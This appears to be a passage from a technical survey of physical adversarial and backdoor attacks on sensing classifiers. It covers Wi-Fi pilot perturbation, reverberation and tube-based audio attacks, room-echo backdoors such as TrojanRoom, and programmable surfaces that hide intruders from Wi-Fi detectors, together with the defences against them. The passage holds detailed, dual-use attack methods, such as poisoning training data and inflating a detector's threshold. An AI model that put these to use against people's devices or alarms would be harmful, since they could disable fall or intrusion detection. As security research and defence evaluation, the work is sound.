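The added signal passes through the same channel, H, as the pilot, so the router can multiply the device's estimate by a factor it chooses without knowing H. But to change the estimate by a particular absolute amount, the router needs H. It measures H from packets that the device sends, since the channel is the same in both directions, but must use the measurement within about 20 milliseconds at 5 GHz if someone is walking.

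The router also has fewer choices than someone who edits the data, because one altered pilot reaches all the device's antennas and multiplies all their estimates by the same factor. GRAW therefore computes the desired change at each antenna, then transmits the pilot whose common factor comes closest to producing those changes.

A gradient attack needs the complete recording of an activity, but the router must alter each pilot before the activity ends. GRAW therefore uses a surrogate classifier to compute perturbations for complete past recordings, then trains a small network to approximate those perturbations from the five most recent channel estimates. It requires no knowledge of the target's network, sampling rate or the stretch of data the target analyses. A remote attack from 2024 also used a surrogate, but still required knowledge of the sampling rate and the stretch of data.

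GRAW is "zero-knowledge" only with respect to the target system. It still needs control of the router's radio hardware, which ordinary Wi-Fi chips do not allow, and channel recordings with activity labels to train the surrogate. The researchers also expect users to switch it on when they want to hide an activity.

On recorded data from five environments, GRAW reduced all seven tested classifiers to the accuracy of random guessing. In a live test with software-defined radios, which let a program control the transmitted waveform, a perturbation 4 dB below the pilots cut the classifier's accuracy by more than half, while 99.7% of packets still arrived correctly. This is a strong disturbance, with about 63% of the pilots' amplitude. The experiments compared GRAW with five other methods that calculate perturbations, but not with random noise of equal strength, so they don't show how much of the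 effect depends on the perturbation's design.

The effect also varied by activity. At a slightly higher strength, one classifier's accuracy dropped to nearly zero for falls but much less for running. A person could use the method to protect their privacy, but somebody who took control of a router could use it to disable a fall detector. Filtering the channel estimates to keep only their main patterns weakened GRAW considerably, and a simpler imitation method worked better than GRAW under that filtering.

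## Reverberation and resonance as the perturbation

Reverberation weakens many added perturbations, but an attacker can also use it as the perturbation. Instead of adding a signal δ to a recording x, the attacker convolves the recording with an impulse response r′:

x′ = x * r′

The attacker looks for an r′ that sounds like an ordinary room but makes the classifier give the wrong answer. *Echo* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) and *AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into attacks on speech systems.

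An added perturbation is easiest to hear in the pauses between words and at high frequencies, where speech is weak. A filter adds nothing to a pause except the tail of the preceding word. People are also used to hearing voices in rooms, so slight reverberation gives them little reason for suspicion. But the same filter can greatly change the classifier's input, because it alters the balance between frequencies that speech systems use to tell vowels and speakers apart. For example, a single echo arriving 5 milliseconds after the direct sound produces a peak every 200 Hz in the frequency response.

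### Why the size of the change is a poor measure

Additive attacks usually limit the largest value of δ or its total energy. Researchers then report the signal-to-noise ratio, which treats the whole difference between the new and the old recording as noise:

SNR = 10 log₁₀ ( P(x) / P(x′ − x) )

where P is the power. This measure doesn't work for filters. Suppose a filter only delays a 500 Hz tone by 1 millisecond, which is half a period. The delayed tone is then the exact opposite of the original at every moment, so the difference has twice the tone's amplitude. The ratio is −6 dB, although the two tones sound the same.

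In an ordinary room of 86 cubic metres with a decay time of 0.5 seconds, the reflected sound is stronger than the direct sound beyond about 0.75 m from a source that radiates equally in all directions. At 3 m, the reflected sound has 16 times the energy, a direct-to-reflected ratio of about −12 dB. A strict limit on the difference between the original and altered signals would therefore exclude most ordinary rooms but still allow a faint hiss that people notice.

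Chen and colleagues compare the attacked recording, x * r′, with the same speech in natural reverberation, x * r, where r is the measured response of a real room, rather than with the dry recording. Compared with the dry recording, the attacked speech had a signal-to-noise ratio below −4 dB and a score below 1.9 on PESQ, a program that predicts how listeners would rate speech on a scale from about 1 to 4.6. Compared with the naturally reverberant speech, it had a ratio of 18.7 to 30.3 dB and a score of 3.1 to 3.8. Unattacked reverberant speech scored about as badly against the dry recording as the attacked speech did, so reverberation causes most of the apparent damage.

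The new reference is fair only if the listener expects reverberation. Someone who knows the talker is holding the phone to their mouth may find any reverberation odd. A small distance between r′ and a real response also does not show that a real room could produce r′.

*ClearMask* limits the filter's response to 30 milliseconds because people hear reflections that arrive within this time as part of the original sound. The filter can still be audible, since these reflections change the colour of a voice. The paper notes that its automatic quality rating is sensitive to such colouration.

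### A different echo for each speech sound

AdvReverb divides a recording at the boundaries between phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, and joins phonemes that are too short. Each of the K segments gets its own impulse response r′ₖ, which starts as a copy of a measured response r. The program convolves each segment with its response and blends the overlapping ends to avoid clicks. It then adjusts the responses to minimise

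L( f(x′), t′ ) + α [ (1/K) Σₖ ‖r − r′ₖ‖ + ‖x * r − x′‖ ]

The first term is small when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer t′. The terms in brackets keep each response close to the real one and the whole recording close to naturally reverberant speech. The weight α determines how much success the attacker gives up for a natural sound.

Chen and colleagues attacked the keyword spotter BC-ResNet, the speaker identifier ECAPA-TDNN and the speech recogniser Wav2Vec2. The table shows how often each network gave the attacker's chosen answer when the attacker knew its internals, and how close the attacked speech was to naturally reverberant speech. The last column gives the success rate when the attacker could only submit recordings and see the network's output.

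| Task | Success, network known | SNR against reverberant speech | Success, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 99% | 30.3 dB | 93% |
| Speaker identity | 97% | 29.1 dB | 100% |
| Full sentences | 95% | 18.7 dB | 73% |

The researchers adjusted α until the attack succeeded at least about 95% of the time, so the high success rates in the second column partly reflect that choice. The distortion needed to reach those rates is more informative, and it was largest for full sentences. The attacks in the last column used music instead of speech. For these, the researchers estimated the gradient by sending the network many slightly altered copies of each recording, which took between 2,300 and 63,103 queries per recording, and the sound quality was worse.

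A real room applies the same impulse response to every word as long as the talker, the microphone and the surroundings stay still. AdvReverb can change the response several times a second. Each response lasts 0.2 seconds by default, or 3,200 adjustable numbers at the usual 16,000 samples per second. With up to five segments a second, the attacker can adjust about as many numbers as the recording has samples. The penalty makes the result resemble that of a room, but the convolution alone restricts the attacker far less than a real room would.

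### What listeners noticed

Thirty volunteers each rated 96 recordings from 0 to 100 by how likely they thought each was to be a noisy adversarial example rather than clean audio. They heard the recordings from a loudspeaker half a metre away and through earphones. Chen and colleagues summarise the ratings as an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where listeners mistake clean recordings for altered ones as often as they mistake altered recordings for clean ones. Guessing gives a rate of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 0.

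The rate was 0.37 for AdvReverb, so the volunteers did only somewhat better than guessing. It was 0.06 to 0.07 for added perturbations of limited strength, and 0.28 for perturbations masked by louder parts of the recording. A defender can remove masked perturbations with a filter that discards whatever people cannot hear. When the researchers adapted both attacks to this filter, the rate fell to 0.07 for the masked perturbation and 0.22 for the reverberation.

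These numbers probably overstate AdvReverb's advantage over added perturbations. Volunteers had to distinguish AdvReverb's recordings from naturally reverberant speech, but they had to distinguish recordings with added perturbations from the originals, which is easier. They were also asked about noise, which a filter doesn't add, so a volunteer who found the reverberation strange might still have rated the recording as clean.

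Software detected the attack more reliably until the attacker accounted for it. One detector adds more reverberation and some noise to a recording and measures how much the network's output changes. Given one attacked and one clean recording, it ranked the attacked one as more suspicious 91% to 95% of the time. When the attacker included the same test in the search, that rate fell to between 55% and 73%, and the attack still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time.

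### Playing a computed reverberation in a real room

AdvReverb's success rates are for files that the researchers fed directly to the networks. They used the loudspeaker only for the listening test. When a loudspeaker plays x * r′ in a room with response h, the microphone receives

y = h * r′ * x + n

so the voice passes through both the computed reverberation and the real one. According to Chen and colleagues, the adversarial responses differ from the natural one mainly in the weak late part, and that part contributes most to the attack's success. The real room's own tail arrives at the same time and could easily cover these details.

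Echo accounts for distortions from the physical environment when it computes the reverberation. Its attacker aims for a chosen wrong answer without knowing how the target network works. Xue and colleagues tested two audio systems, varying the room size, distance and background noise. They report that the attack works digitally and over the air, which makes Echo better evidence than AdvReverb that a computed reverberation can remain effective after playback.

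In both attacks, the attacker chooses a recording, filters it on a computer and plays the result through a loudspeaker. This adds a source of sound but doesn't alter the room. If a user speaks in the same room, the microphone receives h * x + n, and r′ has no effect on the user's voice. To impose r′ on a live voice, the attacker would have to install objects that produce the right echoes. A few panels could set the strength and delay of a few echoes, but they couldn't set thousands of numbers independently. Fixed panels also couldn't switch to another response at the next phoneme. The experiments therefore show that speech networks are sensitive to filtering, but not that an attacker could build a room that exploits this.

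A defender can also try to detect playback. Chen and colleagues suggest that an effective countermeasure is liveness detection, which checks whether a sound comes from a person or a loudspeaker, although it may require extra microphones or other devices.

### Speaking through a tube

In *Tubes Among Us*, Ahmed, Wani and colleagues (2023) altered live speech with a tube. When an attacker speaks through it, a speaker-identification model identifies them as someone else.

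A tube that is open at both ends strengthens sounds whose waves fit its length. A wave travels down the tube, partly reflects at the open end, travels back and reflects again. Each of these reflections inverts the pressure, so the two inversions cancel. After a round trip of 2L, the wave is in step with the sound still entering the tube if 2L is a whole number of wavelengths. With λ = c/f, the resonances are at

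f = nc / (2L),  n = 1, 2, 3, …

In air at 20°C, the speed of sound, c, is 343 metres per second. A 30 cm tube therefore resonates at 343/0.6 ≈ 572 Hz and at multiples of this frequency, such as 1,143 Hz, 1,715 Hz and 2,287 Hz. Six of its resonances lie below 4 kHz, in the range that matters most for speech.

In a real tube, the moving air extends beyond each open end by about 0.6 times the tube's radius. For a 30 cm tube with a radius of 2 cm, this adds 2.4 cm to the effective length and lowers the first resonance to about 529 Hz. The formula also assumes that both ends are open. If the speaker's face closed one end completely, the first resonance would fall to about 286 Hz, and the higher resonances would occur only at odd multiples of that frequency.

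The throat and mouth form a tube too, about 17 cm long in an adult man and nearly closed at the vocal cords. Its resonances, near 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz for a neutral vowel, differ from person to person and help a network identify the speaker. An external tube adds its own peaks in the same range, so the voice seems to come from a differently shaped throat. The pitch barely changes, because the vocal cords still set how often the air pulses.

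Ahmed and colleagues report that a person can reliably impersonate someone else to a speaker-identification model by speaking through a tube. The tube acts as a filter that strengthens frequencies near its resonances, so an attacker could estimate in software how a given tube would change a voice before trying a real one.

However, the attacker has a limited choice of filters because they can change only a few properties of a tube, such as its length and width. They may find no tube that turns their voice into a particular person's.

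The tube attack tolerates small changes in the environment, unlike an attack that depends on phase. Warming the air by 10°C raises the first resonance of a 30 cm tube by only about 10 Hz. The tube also moves with the speaker, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the walls are. The room still adds reverberation after the sound leaves the tube, but speaker-identification systems already have to handle room reverberation.

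The tube is a particular problem for liveness detection. Many systems check for signs that a machine produced the sound, assuming that a person cannot produce a useful adversarial example without electronics. With the tube, a live person is speaking, so there is no loudspeaker to detect. Ahmed and colleagues report that their findings extend to liveness detection and question the use of such systems in phone banking. A detector could instead look for the tube's evenly spaced resonances, but it would have to distinguish them from the effects of small rooms and unusual microphones.

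### Reverberation as protection against voice cloning

The same sensitivity can protect a speaker from voice cloning. A cloning system uses a network called an encoder to summarise the voice in a short recording as a list of numbers, then generates new speech from that list. *ClearMask*, from August 2025, alters recordings before their owner publishes them, so that the encoder extracts the wrong voice.

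The method first removes a few frequencies and then changes the texture of the sound with a style-transfer program. In the last stage, it tries many measured room responses, shortened to at most 30 milliseconds, and picks the one that changes the encoder's output most. It then adjusts this response so that the encoder's output resembles its output for a very different speaker. The search uses three surrogate encoders and stops when the result on one of them no longer improves, because a longer search tends to produce a filter that works only on some encoders.

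The tests used cloning systems that played no part in the search. The table shows how often a speaker-verification network rejected the cloned voice.

| Protection | YourTTS | DiffVC | AGAIN-VC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| Removed frequencies only | 75.6% | 71.3% | 84.0% |
| Style transfer only | 68.0% | 70.6% | 82.2% |
| Reverberation only | 83.5% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| All three | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |

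Reverberation was the most effective single stage. With all three stages, the network also rejected 99.2% of clones from the commercial service ElevenLabs and 98.3% from Play.ht, compared with 1% or fewer without protection. In a test, 28 listeners rated clones made from protected speech as similar to the real voice in fewer than 2% of responses, and never as the same.

The real-time version uses one fixed response for everything a user says. This reverberation alone led to rejection rates of 83.5%, 89.4% and 93.6% on the three systems in the table, almost the same as with a response computed for each recording. The comparison isn't exact because the limits on the fixed response were somewhat looser. Still, a single unchanging filter can mislead several unfamiliar networks whatever the speaker says, which AdvReverb could not show because its filters change. A fixed filter is also closer to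 what a real room or object does. But the response has up to 1,440 adjustable samples, and *ClearMask* applies it in software, so it remains unclear whether a physical structure could reproduce it.

AntiFake, an older method that adds noise, protected speech just as well, so *ClearMask*'s advantage is sound quality. *ClearMask*'s recordings scored 0.65 for intelligibility on a scale from 0 to 1, and AntiFake's scored 0.34. This score compares the recording with the clean original, so harmless reverberation may lower it.

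To see whether an impostor could remove the protection, the researchers tried standard clean-up methods, such as resampling and filtering, and also searched for an inverse of the reverberation. The clones still failed. The researchers attribute this partly to the first two stages, which discard or change information irreversibly, so the test doesn't show how hard it would be to remove the reverberation alone. They also did not test a network trained specifically to remove reverberation.

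### Passive structures since 2025

Little research from 2025 and 2026 uses altered rooms or passive structures to attack sound classifiers. The closest work concerns acoustic metamaterials, structures whose small cavities and channels block, strengthen or delay particular frequencies without a power supply. Two projects from 2025 use them on speech systems, but neither uses them to filter a person's voice so that a classifier mislabels it.

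Ning, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, placed such a structure in front of the attacker's loudspeakers. The loudspeakers send a spoken command as ultrasound, and distortion in the victim's microphone turns it back into ordinary speech frequencies. The structure strengthens the ultrasound and blocks audible leakage. The attack succeeded 76% of the time on average, at a range of 8.85 m, across five voice assistants. It works by adding a signal, and the structure improves how that signal is transmitted. It also depends on the microphone to create new frequencies, which a room response cannot create.

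*MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) protects a voice assistant with a passive structure over the microphone. One part blocks ultrasound from 16 to 40 kHz. Another strengthens sound between 2 and 4 kHz, which disrupts adversarial recordings but barely affects the recognition of normal commands. On nine devices, the structure stopped every tested case of five adversarial attacks within the attacks' normal range.

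The experiment shows that a small object at the microphone can change speech enough to alter a recogniser's output. Using such an object for an attack would be harder than using it for defence. Almost any strong filter may break an adversarial recording, because these recordings depend on fine details, but ordinary speech survives many filters. To make a recogniser mishear ordinary speech as a chosen command, an attacker would need a particular filter that works on words they do not control.

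Size is a further constraint. A simple cavity closed at one end resonates when its effective depth is a quarter of a wavelength, which is 5 mm at 16 kHz, 4.3 cm at 2 kHz and 17 cm at 500 Hz. Designers can fold a long channel into a compact coil, as *MetaGuardian* does for its speech band. But a simple resonator affects only a narrow band, and Ning, Wang and Tang estimate that blocking 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 conventional units. They reduced this to three by placing the units close enough to interact. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether such a structure, placed in a room or over a microphone, can make a classifier give an attacker's chosen label to ordinary live speech.

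## A room's echo as the trigger of a backdoor

An attacker who uses a filter to mislead a classifier normally has to exploit a weakness the classifier already has, and a real room may be unable to produce the filter this requires. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose a filter that an existing room produces and alter the training data so that the classifier learns to react to it.

The attacker applies a trigger T to some training samples and gives them a false label t′. The developer then unknowingly trains the network to

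minimise over θ: average over clean samples of L( f_θ(x), t ) + average over poisoned samples of L( f_θ(T(x)), t′ )

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The clean samples keep the network accurate on ordinary inputs, so a standard accuracy test reveals nothing unusual. In TrojanRoom, the attack that Chen and colleagues presented in *Devil in the Room* in 2024, the trigger is the room impulse response.

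### Why added triggers are fragile

Most earlier audio backdoors used an added sound as the trigger, such as a tone, ultrasound or background noise. In a room, echo and noise distort this sound, so it no longer matches the trigger the network learned. Many speech systems also discard frequencies above 8 kHz, including ultrasound. When Chen and colleagues reproduced four such attacks and played the samples in real rooms, tones and ultrasound succeeded much less often. A trigger optimised to survive playback succeeded 35% to 98% of the time, depending on the network. Background noise worked well but made two networks noticeably worse at recognising normal speech.

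Added triggers did better in a later test. In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) played poisoned samples in a meeting room and recorded them on three phones. A tone, an environmental sound and the TrojanRoom trigger all succeeded every time against a speaker recogniser. Against a command recogniser, they succeeded 90%, 100% and 93% of the time, but each trigger had only 30 recordings, so these differences mean little. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* still relies on added sounds, and requires them to work without drowning out the speech.

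So not all added triggers are fragile. The clearer advantage of a room's echo is that the attacker doesn't have to play anything.

### From floor plan to trigger

TrojanRoom assumes that the attacker can't openly measure the room's response and has to estimate it. The first step is to estimate the decay time from the room's size and materials with Eyring's formula:

T60 = 24 ln(10) V / ( −c S ln(1 − α) )

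Here V is the room's volume, S its total surface area, c the speed of sound and α the average share of sound energy that the surfaces absorb. The decay time, the room's three dimensions and the positions of talker and device make ten numbers, the same ten that Schönherr and colleagues needed to simulate rooms. A generative network, trained on tens of thousands of measured and simulated responses, turns these numbers into plausible impulse responses. It also takes random numbers as input, so it can produce many different responses for one room. The decay times of the generated responses were, on average, within 0.1 seconds of the real room's.

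The paper's estimates from Eyring's formula were within 0.06 seconds of the measured decay times in all five test rooms, but the absorption values it lists don't reproduce these estimates. For a room of 6.8 by 5.85 m, the listed values give about 0.8 seconds, whereas the measured time was 1.29 seconds. Across the five rooms, the discrepancy is 24% to 58%. The listed values apply at 1 kHz, and the researchers may also have used others, but an attacker who looked up materials in a table might get a much worse estimate than the paper suggests.

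The attacker must then hide the poisoned samples. Developers routinely convolve training speech with room responses so that the finished system works at a distance. TrojanRoom poisons samples during this step, when reverberant speech is expected. The remaining samples receive the responses of other rooms and keep their true labels.

To keep ordinary users from activating the backdoor, TrojanRoom poisons only one class of samples, such as recordings of a word that is not a system command or of a speaker who is not enrolled. The network learns to give the false label only when a sample from this class also has the room's echo.

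### Success in five rooms

The feasibility test used a measured response instead of an estimate. A loudspeaker played the triggered speech 1.5 m from the microphone and the normal speech 0.2 m from it. The attack succeeded about 98% of the time, and poisoning lowered accuracy on normal speech by less than 2.5 percentage points.

This arrangement doesn't show that the networks recognised the particular room, because a network that reacted to any distant speech would have done just as well. In a room of that size with a decay time of 0.5 seconds, the direct sound has about 14 times the energy of the reflections at 0.2 m, but only a quarter of their energy at 1.5 m.

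The main experiment kept this arrangement but used estimated responses. It covered six networks and five rooms, which were 3.5 to 9.4 m long and had decay times of 0.56 to 1.97 seconds. The table gives the range over the three networks tested on each task, averaged over the rooms.

| Task | Attack success | Change in normal accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 commands | 93–95% | −2.7 to −2.1 |
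| 35 commands | 94–99% | −2.2 to −0.5 |
| 100 speakers | 97–100% | −0.9 to +1.5 |
| 250 speakers | 100% | −1.7 to +1.4 |

The paper counts speech both with and without reverberation as normal, and doesn't report results for the two separately. The small loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show how often a legitimate user on the far side of the room would activate the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues also moved the loudspeaker to 41 positions in one room, some more than 5 m from the microphone. The attack's success rate was lowest right next to the microphone, at 63% for command recognition and 86% for speaker recognition, because the echo is relatively weak there. At every other position it was at least 81% for command recognition and 91% for speaker recognition.

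The attack was less reliable with live voices than with the loudspeaker. When five volunteers spoke from 1.5 m away, it succeeded 86% to 100% of the time against speaker recognition, but only 43% to 95% against command recognition. None of the volunteers' voices were in the training data, so the attacker doesn't need to supply recordings of their own voice. That makes the attack more practical, but it also suggests that a harmless guest could be identified as the target speaker by accident.

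In *You Are the Trigger* (October 2026), Krčo, Dodd and colleagues trained speech recognisers to produce a false transcript whenever one particular person speaks. The attack succeeded on 90% of the target's recordings with Whisper-medium and 97% with Parakeet, while on average at most 2% of other speakers' recordings activated it. The attacker doesn't need to be in the room. The trigger is the speaker, so it doesn't depend on a particular room's echo.

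### How specific the echo is

Chen and colleagues also measured responses in ten rooms, grouped into five pairs with similar dimensions and wall materials. They trained networks on the echo of one room and tested them with speech convolved with the echo of another. The averages in the table are calculated from the paper's results for each pair of rooms.

| Room used to activate the backdoor | Commands: range (average) | Speakers: range (average) |
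|---|---|---|
| The same room | 89–98% (93%) | 93–100% (99%) |
| A similar room | 37–69% (51%) | 42–92% (68%) |
| A different kind of room | 2–43% (19%) | 0–42% (14%) |

The networks probably respond to coarse properties of the reverberation that vary less within a room than the fine details do, such as the decay time and the overall balance of frequencies. They evidently don't react to reverberation in general, which answers the main doubt about the feasibility test. They don't depend on the exact impulse response either, since even small movements change its fine details and the attack worked at positions 80 cm apart. A response to coarse properties would also explain why an estimate from ten numbers is good enough.

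This tolerance makes it harder to confine the backdoor to one room. An office building or hotel may have dozens of nearly identical rooms, and the results for similar pairs suggest that many of them would activate the backdoor at least sometimes.

The attack also tolerated some changes within the room. Its success rate fell slightly when up to ten people walked around, and hardly at all when the researchers added or removed chairs, but it fell sharply when they rearranged the desks and chairs. An attacker who prepares a backdoor months in advance therefore risks a much lower success rate if someone rearranges the furniture before the attack.

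The *STEP* playback test is further evidence that the backdoor tolerates additional echo. Wang and colleagues played samples that already contained the trigger in the meeting room, which added its own echo, and nearly all of the attacks still succeeded.

### Access to the training data

According to Chen and colleagues, the person who poisons the training data could be someone who publishes a speech dataset or works for the developer. The attack required poisoning at least 5% of the training data for speaker recognition and 6% for command recognition, or about 1,850 recordings in the smaller command dataset.

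An attacker who only supplies recordings has a further problem, because the developer usually adds the reverberation. The attacker would have to submit speech that is already reverberant, and the developer's software might then add a second echo. The reproduction by Wang and colleagues suggests that the attack can still work. They inserted the trigger before ordinary augmentation and achieved 97.9% success, although they poisoned 20% of the data.

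### Listeners and defences

Thirty volunteers tried to pick out poisoned samples. They flagged 22% of the samples with a room trigger, compared with 50% to 87% of those with added triggers. The paper doesn't report how often they flagged clean samples, so the 22% may be little more than guessing. These results matter mainly for people who inspect the training data, because bystanders during the attack itself just hear someone speaking in a room.

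Liveness detectors also had trouble recognizing the attack because, as with speech through a tube, there was no loudspeaker to detect. Two detectors had equal error rates of 19% and 13% on a standard collection of live and replayed speech, but 42% and 39% when separating the volunteers' attack speech from their normal speech.

Chen and colleagues tried several defences designed for backdoors in general:

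- Removing the least active parts of the network and retraining the rest left the backdoor in place, because it shared neurons with normal recognition.
- Discarding the 15% of training samples with the most unusual internal representations removed only 1.2% of the poisoned command samples and 18.9% of the poisoned speaker samples. Discarding samples at random would have removed about 15%.
- Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small added pattern that forces a particular label, gave an anomaly score of 1.94, just below its alarm threshold of 2. It has no way to represent a trigger that is a convolution.

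Cancelling the echo weakened the attack but harmed normal recognition when legitimate users spoke from a distance. The method also needs a clean copy of the speech, which a device doesn't have when a person talks to it.

*STEP*, from March 2026, exploits the trigger's dependence on acoustics. It alters each recording in 11 ways, for example by adding noise or another room's echo, and checks whether the label changes, which often happens with poisoned speech but shouldn't with normal speech. *STEP* also mixes the recording with other speech to find triggers that are suspiciously hard to disrupt. In tests with files, it ranked a TrojanRoom sample as more suspicious than a clean one 95.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for STRIP, an older method that uses only mixing. It also detected every successful attack in the playback test.

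*STEP* had an equal error rate of 7.5% against TrojanRoom, meaning that it missed 7.5% of attacks and flagged 7.5% of legitimate commands. At that rate, a household that gives 50 commands a day would get about four false alarms daily, so a practical system would need a threshold that flags fewer commands and would miss more attacks. Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who designs the trigger to evade *STEP*.

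### Backdoors in radio systems

Radio researchers have also built backdoors activated by a change in propagation. *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bi, Singha and colleagues, 2025) uses a piece of metal about the size of a smartphone as the trigger for a radar that recognises hand gestures. The metal emits nothing but changes the reflected wave, so the system mistakes a push for a pull, for example. The attacker has to contribute poisoned training samples and know the system's general design. They can carry the metal hidden under their clothing, whereas a TrojanRoom attacker depends on one room staying the same.

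Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction*, used the channel's statistics as the trigger. Their target is a receiver that reconstructs transmitted pictures, not a classifier. It works normally until the channel shows a certain type of fading or level of noise, and then outputs a picture chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time in simulation, but the attacker controlled the entire training process. Fading is a much less specific trigger than a room's echo. Rayleigh fading is common in cities, so many users could activate the backdoor by accident. Wan, Shen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for systems with several users.

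As in TrojanRoom, physical distortion creates the trigger in a radio backdoor from March 2026, but the distortion occurs in the transmitter rather than in a room. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, pushed a simulated power amplifier beyond its limit, clipping the peaks of some training signals. With 5% of the signals poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time, and accuracy on signals without the trigger stayed within about 2% of the clean model's. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and a third defence failed to detect the backdoor.

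To activate the backdoor, the attacker transmits an estimate of the distortion at the same time as the legitimate signal. The trigger therefore comes from the attacker rather than the propagation environment, and the attacker faces the usual difficulties of an added signal. The simulation leaves out these difficulties when it activates the backdoor, because it adds the trigger directly to the test signal without a separate channel from the attacker to the receiver.

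## Programmable surfaces that imitate or hide movement

A programmable surface reflects radio waves from other devices. By varying the reflection over time, an attacker can make a Wi-Fi sensing system report false movement or miss real movement. Unlike a backdoor, this requires no access to the training data. Residents can use the same technique to prevent someone outside from tracking them through the wall.

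### One path for every element

The surfaces in these experiments are flat circuit boards, 31 to 43 cm wide, with 256 reflecting elements in a 16 by 16 grid. Each element is a metal patch connected to one or more diodes, and switching a diode changes the phase of the reflected wave. The simplest elements have two states, which multiply the reflected wave by +1 or −1, while others have four states with phases 90 degrees apart.

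Each element adds one path from the transmitter to the receiver, so the channel becomes

H(t) = H_static + H_movement(t) + H_surface(t)

H_surface(t) = Σ_l r_l(t) H_l

Here H_l is the channel from the transmitter to element l and on to the receiver, and r_l is the element's reflection coefficient. The attacker chooses the coefficients, but the room and the positions of the devices determine every H_l. Kortz and colleagues point out that the sum is idealised because it ignores how neighbouring elements affect one another.

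The choice of coefficients greatly affects the strength of the combined signal. Suppose all 256 paths have the same strength g and arrive with unrelated phases. With random coefficients, their sum typically has a strength of about 16g. With two states per element, an attacker can bring every path to within 90 degrees of a chosen phase, which raises the sum to about 163g. With four states, the attacker can bring every path to within 45 degrees, and the sum is about 230g. A well-chosen setting therefore produces a signal with 10 to 14 times the amplitude of a random one, but to find it the attacker must know roughly where the transmitter and receiver are.

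Distance matters more than it does for an ordinary path because the wave spreads out on its way to the surface and again on its way to the receiver. In open space, the amplitude of H_l is inversely proportional to the product of the two distances. If the transmitter and receiver are 4 m apart, a surface near the line between them contributes 3.6 times as much amplitude at 30 cm from one device as halfway between them.

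### How switching produces a false Doppler shift

A walking person produces a Doppler shift by changing the length of a reflected path. A surface on a wall can't do that, but it can change the channel repeatedly. Suppose nobody moves, and the surface alternates between two settings that produce the channels H_a and H_b. If it spends half of each cycle in each setting, then

H(t) = (H_a + H_b)/2 + q(t) (H_a − H_b)/2

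where q(t) is a square wave that alternates between +1 and −1. If the cycle lasts T seconds, the square wave is a sum of sine waves:

q(t) = (4/π) [ sin(2πt/T) + ⅓ sin(6πt/T) + ⅕ sin(10πt/T) + … ]

The spectrogram therefore shows lines at 1/T and its odd multiples, where T is the length of the cycle. A cycle of 50 milliseconds produces lines at 20, 60 and 100 Hz, and the 60 Hz line has a third of the amplitude of the 20 Hz line. *RISiren* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the range of human movement as 0 to 80 Hz, so the first two lines fall inside it. Jiang, Yang and colleagues observed the 20 Hz line with ordinary Wi-Fi devices 3 m apart. At 5.5 GHz, a person moving directly away from both antennas at 0.55 metres per second would also produce a 20 Hz line.

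The strength of the lines depends on the difference between H_a and H_b. Many Wi-Fi systems discard the unreliable phase and keep only the amplitude, so the relative phase of the surface's reflection matters. For example, if the static channel has strength 1 and the surface alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, a reflection in phase with the static channel makes the amplitude alternate between 1.1 and 0.9. If the reflection is 90 degrees out of phase, the amplitude is about 1.005 in both settings and the lines disappear. When the receiver has several antennas, the attacker is less likely to have this problem on every path at once.

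A real walk produces a ridge that rises and falls as the body and limbs speed up and slow down, not a steady line. An attacker can imitate this by varying the switching cycle. But the channel still jumps from one setting to the other, whereas a moving body changes it smoothly. A defender can use these jumps to recognise RISiren and cancel its effect. Fast switching can also disrupt data reception, as in the environment reconfiguration attack of 2022, but that attack doesn't target a classifier.

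### Hiding an intruder

Wi-Fi intrusion detectors sound an alarm when the channel fluctuates more than usual. The usual level differs between homes and over the course of a day, so many detectors adjust their threshold to it. If σ(t) is the current fluctuation and σ_quiet is the largest fluctuation in the preceding quiet period, the detector sounds the alarm when

σ(t) > δ σ_quiet

where δ is a fixed factor. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *RIStealth*, attacked both sides of this inequality. Their intruder first uses a surface to keep σ(t) low, then uses it to raise σ_quiet.

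On the way in, the intruder holds the surface, which deflects the waves towards the floor. Less of the reflection reaches the receiver, so walking causes less fluctuation. In a simulation, making the reflections cancel at the receiver left strong reflections in neighbouring directions, so a small error in aim would have exposed the intruder. Carrying an inactive surface can be worse than carrying none. When it faced the midpoint between the transmitter and receiver, it acted as a mirror and increased the fluctuation. Deflection also becomes less effective as the intruder approaches the devices, because the surface covers only part of the body.

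Once close enough, the intruder puts the surface down and uses it to add a slowly growing fluctuation. As long as the fluctuation stays below the current threshold, the detector treats it as background noise and raises the threshold. Suppose δ is 3 and the quiet fluctuation is 1, so the threshold is 3. An artificial fluctuation of 2 doesn't set off the alarm but raises the threshold to 6. The intruder can then cause a fluctuation of 5 without setting off the alarm, even with the artificial one still present, because independent fluctuations of 5 and 2 combine to about 5.4.

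Zhou and colleagues tested the attack in a classroom on their own reproduction of a published detector, with one transmitter and one receiver about 4 m apart. Without the surface, the detector caught 95.1% of intrusions and had a false alarm rate of 1.13%. Four volunteers then carried out the complete attack about 30 times each, and the detector caught 16.4% of these attempts. Walking to the spot where they placed the surface took about 2 seconds, and raising the threshold took about 20 seconds.

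Raising the threshold contributed more than deflecting the waves. The short walk in set off the alarm in only about 55% of trials without the surface and about 10% with it. For the longer walk afterwards, the surface reduced the rate from about 95% to about 15%. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues divided the monitored area into 1 m squares and looked for connected squares where a walking person set off the alarm less than 20% of the time. Without an attack, these squares made up less than 10% of the area. After the surface had raised the threshold, they made up at least half of it for all six positions of the surface.

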